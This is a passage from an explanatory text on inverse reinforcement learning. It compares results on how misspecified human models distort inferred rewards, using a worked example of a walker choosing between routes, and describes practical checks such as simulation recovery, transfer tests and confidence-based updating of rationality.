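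This estimate ignores the order of the choices, so it treats the learner as experienced. It works in the long run because later choices outnumber the early ones. Suppose the walker picks routes at random for 100 trips and then takes the short path a quarter of the time. After 300 more trips, the estimate from all the trips is θ = 13.9 instead of 15.5. After 3,000 more, it is 15.3.

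## How errors in the human model distort the reward, and how to detect them

No human model is exactly right, so an observer needs to know how much the model's errors change the inferred reward. Chan and colleagues found that mistaking a bias for noise can leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour. Researchers who have studied the question in more general terms reach nearly opposite conclusions.

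### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compare the person's true policy π* with the policy π̃ that the observer's model predicts for the same θ. They measure the difference in a state by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ_a π*(a | s) log[π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s)]

This is zero when the two policies agree, and large when the person often does things that the model considers unlikely.

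Suppose the walker thinks the chance of a fall is 0.22, but the observer assumes 0.2. If the walker crosses the ice on 25 per cent of trips and β = 1, the true θ is 14.1, but the observer infers 15.5. At the true θ, the observer's model predicts that the walker crosses the ice on 31 per cent of trips, a divergence of 0.008 from the actual behaviour.

Under a condition called strong log-concavity, Hong and colleagues bound the error in θ:

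(inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × average KL

The average is over the states the person visits. The constant c is the minimum downward curvature of any action's log-probability as θ changes, and the condition is that c is above zero.

With unlimited data, the inferred θ minimises the model's average log loss on the person's choices. At the true θ, this loss exceeds the lowest value any model could achieve by exactly the average KL, so the loss at the inferred θ can't be lower by more than that. The loss curves upwards from its minimum with curvature at least c, so it would be much higher at a θ far from the inferred one. The true θ therefore can't be far from the inferred one.

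For the walker, the curvature is 0.04 × p(1 − p), where p is the predicted share of short trips. If the observer considers only values of θ from 0 to 30, c is 0.0007 and the error can be at most 4.7. The actual error is 1.4. If θ has no upper limit, the curvature can get arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no bound. Because the bound applies to the squared error, reducing the model's divergence to a hundredth reduces the maximum possible error only to a tenth.

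Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself when the person has the wrong dynamics in mind:

average KL ≤ [2|A|R_max / (1 − γ)²] × Δ

Here Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities of the next state. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the coefficient of Δ is 40,000, so even when Δ = 0.001 the bound on the divergence is 40, far too large to be useful. A similar bound holds for a wrong discount factor.

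### When log-concavity fails

Roughly, log-concavity means that once an action starts to become less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues give an example where the condition fails. On a three-by-three grid, going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so it is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If someone usually goes up, θ could be 1 or 9, and a trivial error in the model could switch the estimate from one to the other.

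They also prove that without the condition, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce a huge error in θ. The proof applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any recorded set of actions, there could be a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that at the true θ they favour those particular actions more than the model predicts. If each of these preferences covers a narrow enough range of angles, the divergence is tiny. But the observer doesn't know about the preferences and infers whatever θ best explains the actions without them, even though the true θ could be almost anywhere.

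A real person is unlikely to have preferences that match the recorded actions so exactly. The walker can't have such preferences, because with only two routes, a small divergence means the shares of trips are nearly right.

Hong and colleagues tested more natural errors on three small grids with lava, a nearby reward worth 1 and a distant goal worth an unknown amount, θ. The simulated people either underestimated the 30 per cent chance of slipping in the wrong direction or discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, small divergences went with small errors in the inferred θ. The same was true in Lunar Lander, where θ was the position of the landing pad and the simulated players misjudged the engines or were still learning.

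A test with human data used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander and a policy trained to imitate them. The players often crashed before moving far enough sideways, apparently because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The observer's model of the players mixed this imitation policy with a near-optimal one, and the observer inferred the landing pad's position more accurately as the imitation policy's share increased.

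This result is encouraging but limited. The mixture was bound to end at the right answer, because at full share it was identical to the policy the researchers treated as the truth. A psychologist improving a model of planning has no such guarantee. Each experiment also had only one unknown reward parameter, so errors in different parameters couldn't offset each other.

### When small errors become large

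Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask for a stronger guarantee. They assume the observer knows the person's policy exactly and infers a reward that would produce that policy under the observer's model. They call the model robust if every such reward is close to the true reward, whatever the true reward is.

Two rewards are "close" here if they rank policies in nearly the same order. To measure this, Skalse and Abate first replace each reward with the smallest equivalent one. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by shaping, or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. They then scale both rewards to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most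 pairs of rewards.

By this measure, they prove that no error in the dynamics is small enough to be safe. Suppose again that the walker believes the chance of a fall is 0.22 when it is really 0.2. The observer now allows any reward for a fall and any reward for crossing safely. These two rewards produce the same choices:

| Reward for a fall | Reward for crossing safely | Value of the short path at the believed 0.22 | Value of the short path at the real 0.2 |
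|---|---|---|---|
| −14.1 | 0 | −4.1 | −3.8 |
| −1,000 | 278 | −4.1 | 21.5 |

The long road is worth −3, so at the real chance of falling it is the better route under the first reward and much worse under the second. When two such rewards are almost 1 apart, any estimate made from the choices alone must differ from at least one of them by almost 0.5 or more.

A wrong discount factor has the same effect. Suppose the walker discounts by 0.98 a step, and the observer assumes 0.99. Adding a reward of 980 for reaching the first point on the long road and a penalty of 1,000 for walking on from there changes nothing for the walker, because 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0. Under the observer's discount factor, it makes the long road 10 steps worse, because 980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10. If the two discount factors were closer, a larger reward and penalty could produce the same error.

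Skalse and Abate also prove that under any continuous human model, including the Boltzmann rule, two almost identical policies can come from rewards with opposite rankings. With β = 1, a walker with θ = 9.9 crosses the ice on 50.5 per cent of trips, and one with θ = 10.1 on 49.5 per cent, so a tiny error in the observed share is enough to confuse the two. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge that their proof there shows this problem only for rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. But excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because shaping can make a reward look large without affecting any choice.

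An error in the Boltzmann rule is harmless when the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann chooser with a slightly different reward would. Villin and colleagues prove that the reward their active method infers in this case transfers about as well as that slightly different reward does. Skalse and Abate had already shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a wrong β is also harmless, because it only rescales the reward and leaves the ranking of policies the same.

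This works only if the observer can rescale the whole reward. An observer who fixes the weight on a step at −1 and assumes β = 2 when it is really 1 infers θ = 12.7 instead of 15.5. The observer then predicts that the walker will use the gritted path on 97 per cent of trips instead of 84 per cent.

### Why the conclusions differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A few parameters that the data can identify | Any reward for any transition, unless the observer rules some out |
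| Error in the reward | Distance between parameter values | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
| Cases that count | The person's actual reward | The worst case over all possible rewards |
| Effect of slightly wrong dynamics | A small error, if log-concavity holds | Possibly a very large error |

The measures of error can disagree completely. At the walker's junction there are only two routes to rank, so Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the largest possible, between θ = 9.9 and θ = 10.1, and zero between θ = 10.1 and θ = 1,000. Yet the parameter values differ by only 0.2 in the first pair and by 989.9 in the second.

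Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters can't tell us whether it is safe to act on the inferred reward. Their measure bounds the loss from acting on it, but only as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. That fraction can be large even when the loss is small. For example, a guide who confuses 9.9 with 10.1 makes the worst possible choice at this junction but loses only a fiftieth of a step. Hong and colleagues chose parameter distance because the observer may not know where the reward will be used, and some environments can turn any small error into a large loss.

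Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which rewards the observer allows. If the reward depends only on steps and falls, the walker's slightly wrong belief changes θ from 14.1 to 15.5 and cannot cause a worse error. The observer cannot infer the reward of 278 for crossing safely because there is no feature for it. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards to get around their results, but warn that the true reward must be among those that remain. A neural network that can assign any reward to any transition has no such restriction, so its only protection is whatever its training happens to favour.

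An observer can't use either result to calculate the error for a real person, because nobody knows how that person would behave under other rewards. The observer has to look for signs of error instead, starting with the easiest checks.

### Recover a known reward from simulated choices

Before using human data, the observer can pick a value of θ, simulate choices with the human model, and see whether the method returns that value. Repeating this for many values of θ exposes programming errors, parameters that the data can't separate, and datasets that are too small. With θ = 15.5 and β = 1, a simulated walker who makes four trips takes the long road every time in 32 per cent of runs. In those runs, the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

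The observer should then simulate people who don't fit the model, as Hong and colleagues did, and analyse their choices with the original model. This shows how much a particular bias would distort the inferred reward if real people had it. For example, one-step planning made a θ of 5.5 look like 15.5.

Simulation can't show whether people behave as the model assumes, so a method that recovers every simulated reward may still fail on human choices. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found detectable differences between data from people and data from the standard models.

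### Predict held-out choices and compare with plain imitation

Next, the observer fits the model to some of the human data and predicts the rest. Holding out whole people or whole episodes is best, since neighbouring choices in one episode are often nearly identical. Log loss is a better score than accuracy because it also penalises overconfidence.

Behavioural cloning is a good baseline for judging a human model's prediction score because it needs no human model itself. If cloning predicts clearly better than the human model in familiar situations, the behaviour has regularities that the human model can't represent.

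Suppose the one-step walker also uses the junction where the short path saves five steps, and crosses the ice on a quarter of trips at both junctions. An observer who assumes full planning with β = 1 gets the best overall fit at θ = 25.8, which predicts crossings on 4 per cent of trips at the first junction and 46 per cent at the second. The average log loss is 0.74, compared with 0.56 for copying the observed shares. The gap is a sign that the model is wrong, but it doesn't identify the error. Kim and colleagues' model of pedestrians and drivers also predicted less accurately than cloning, so it presumably misses something about them too.

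Finding no gap is much weaker evidence. Short sight, a liking for the scenery and an overestimate of the risk all fitted the behaviour at the first junction perfectly. Good prediction shows that the reward and the human model together match the behaviour, but not that either is right, because an error in one can cancel an error in the other.

### Predict behaviour after the dynamics change

Errors that cancel in one environment may not cancel in another. The observer can therefore estimate θ before the environment changes, keep it fixed, put the new dynamics into the planner and compare the predictions with what people do. For example, once the ice is gritted, the predicted share of short trips is 84 per cent for the walker with θ = 15.5 and 47 per cent for the one who enjoys the scenery. About ten trips are enough, on average, to favour the right explanation by 20 to 1.

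This is a harder test than predicting held-out choices, but a failure has more than one explanation. A walker who hasn't heard about the grit will still cross a quarter of the time. A copied policy would predict that perfectly, and the observer might reject a correct reward. The observer can reduce this risk by making sure that people know about the change and have had time to get used to it.

Passing a transfer test shows only that the reward works for changes like the one tested. No change in the dynamics can reveal that the reward and the planner both have the wrong sign. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred with the standard human models isn't guaranteed to transfer to arbitrary new dynamics or discount factors, even when the model is right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead treats the agent's whole model of the world as uncertain and predicts a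 range of actions the agent might take after the environment shifts.

### Vary β, the discount factor and the horizon

Many conclusions don't depend on the exact value of θ. An observer who wants to know which route is better for the walker only needs to know whether θ is above 10. Refitting the model under different assumptions shows whether the answer changes:

| Assumption | Inferred θ | Better route, without discounting |
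|---|---|---|
| β = 1, full planning, no discounting | 15.5 | Long road |
| β = 0.5 | 21.0 | Long road |
| β = 2 | 12.7 | Long road |
| γ = 0.9 | 14.0 | Long road |
| γ = 0.5 | 9.2 | Short path |
| Looks two steps ahead | 10.5 | Long road |
| Looks one step ahead | 5.5 | Short path |

The advice is the same for every positive β, because a full planner who usually takes the long road must have θ above 10. It also stays the same for any discount factor above 0.57. The horizon matters more, so an observer with limited time should find out how far ahead the walker looks before trying to measure β.

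The range of values should reflect real uncertainty. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so trying only 0.98 and 0.99 would give false reassurance. Agreement between the rows also can't show whether an assumption they all share is wrong. Every row here assumes the walker knows the true risk on the ice. If the walker believes it is 0.4, every θ in the table halves, and the advice changes in four of the five rows that favour the long road. In the fifth, with β = 0.5, θ stays only just above 10.

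### Treat a low β as a warning

β usually describes how consistently a person chooses well. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, interpret it instead as the observer's confidence in the model. If a person seems to act at random, the model may be missing whatever they are responding to. Fisac and colleagues therefore update β and θ together after each action:

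b_{t+1}(β, θ) ∝ P(a_t | s_t; β, θ) × b_t(β, θ)

Here b_t is the probability the observer assigns to each pair of values at time t. About ten values of β are enough, so the update is fast enough for a moving robot.

Confidence falls much faster than it rises. Suppose someone in a corridor is heading for a known goal, so a step away from it wastes two steps, and the observer considers only β = 10 and β = 0.05. One step away from the goal favours the low value by about 230 million to 1, and the person would have to take around 30 steps towards the goal to cancel this. Fisac and colleagues let confidence recover by slightly evening out the probabilities of the β values between observations, so that old evidence gradually counts for less.

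They recorded 16 people walking a total of 48 paths, then replayed the recordings while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. The quadcopter expected people to walk straight to a goal, and rejected routes with more than a 1 per cent estimated chance of collision at any point. The researchers compared the updated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10:

- **The person walked to a known goal.** All three versions were about equally safe and fast.
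- **The person walked round a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about.** With the updated β, the quadcopter generally kept further from the person than with either fixed value, and also reached its destination sooner.
- **The person visited two known goals and then an unknown one.** All three versions kept a similar distance, but the updated β saved several seconds.

The fixed values were at opposite extremes, so the experiment doesn't show that updating β beats a well-chosen constant. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the quadcopter. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses the same signal and sets the lowest β based on how wide a range of human actions the robot should guard against.

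The one-step walker shows why the warning matters for inference as well as for safety. With β fixed at 1, the full-planning model fitted the walker's choices at the two junctions badly. If the observer also estimates β and allows θ up to 100, the best fit is β = 0.07 and θ = 100. This fit predicts 23 and 27 per cent short trips, close to the true 25 per cent at both junctions, and its log loss is almost as low as that of plain imitation. But the walker's real values are β = 1 and θ = 5.5. The model now predicts well with a reward about 18 times its true value, and the very low β is the only sign of the error.

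A low β can mean either that the person is careless or that the model is inadequate. β can stay high even when the model misses a bias, if the inferred reward fully accounts for the bias's effects, as when short-sighted planning looks like a liking for scenery. The observer also needs an independent scale for the reward, such as a fixed penalty for each step, because otherwise β has no definite value.

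Where the surprising choices occur can help explain them. If they are spread evenly over the record, the person may simply be inconsistent. If they cluster in one place, as they would around the coffee spill, the reward probably lacks a feature that matters there, or the person knows something that isn't in the record.

### Ask the person what the features miss

A person can sometimes settle what their behaviour leaves open. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot that learns to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The demonstrator keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. Either the laptop doesn't matter, or the demonstrator had too much else to think about. Merker and colleagues give every feature its own rationality coefficient:

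P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + β_kθ_kφ_k(τ))

Here τ is a path and φ_i(τ) is its total for feature i. Only the product β_iθ_i affects behaviour, so not caring about a feature looks the same as not attending to it. Their method asks for help:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrations in which the person did or didn't attend to the feature, and find the most probable set of neglected features.
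3. Name those features to the person, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and request new demonstrations.
4. Fit all the demonstrations together, with a high β for the features that the person attended to in each set and a low β for the rest.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this usually recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. It made less difference when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that were good on the other features tended to be good on height too.

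Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. The robot either gave no guidance, showed the path it would take, or named the feature it was unsure about. Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test paths. The reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but got worse by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed the path.

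That difference comes largely from step 4, which the researchers applied only when the robot had named a feature. Without that step, naming the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied step 4 to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. People reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot's path often misjudged what it had got wrong. But naming the feature didn't reduce their workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

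The study didn't test whether the method can detect neglect in real people, because the robot always named the right feature. The participants also knew in advance that all four features mattered, so none of them could answer that they didn't care about the laptop.

Merker and colleagues assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so their method can't discover one that isn't on the list. To find a missing feature, the observer needs to ask a more open question about the places where the model predicts badly. A robot that asked why everyone was walking round an empty patch of floor could learn about the coffee. If asked about the long road, a walker who likes the view could say so, though someone who takes that road out of habit might give the same answer.
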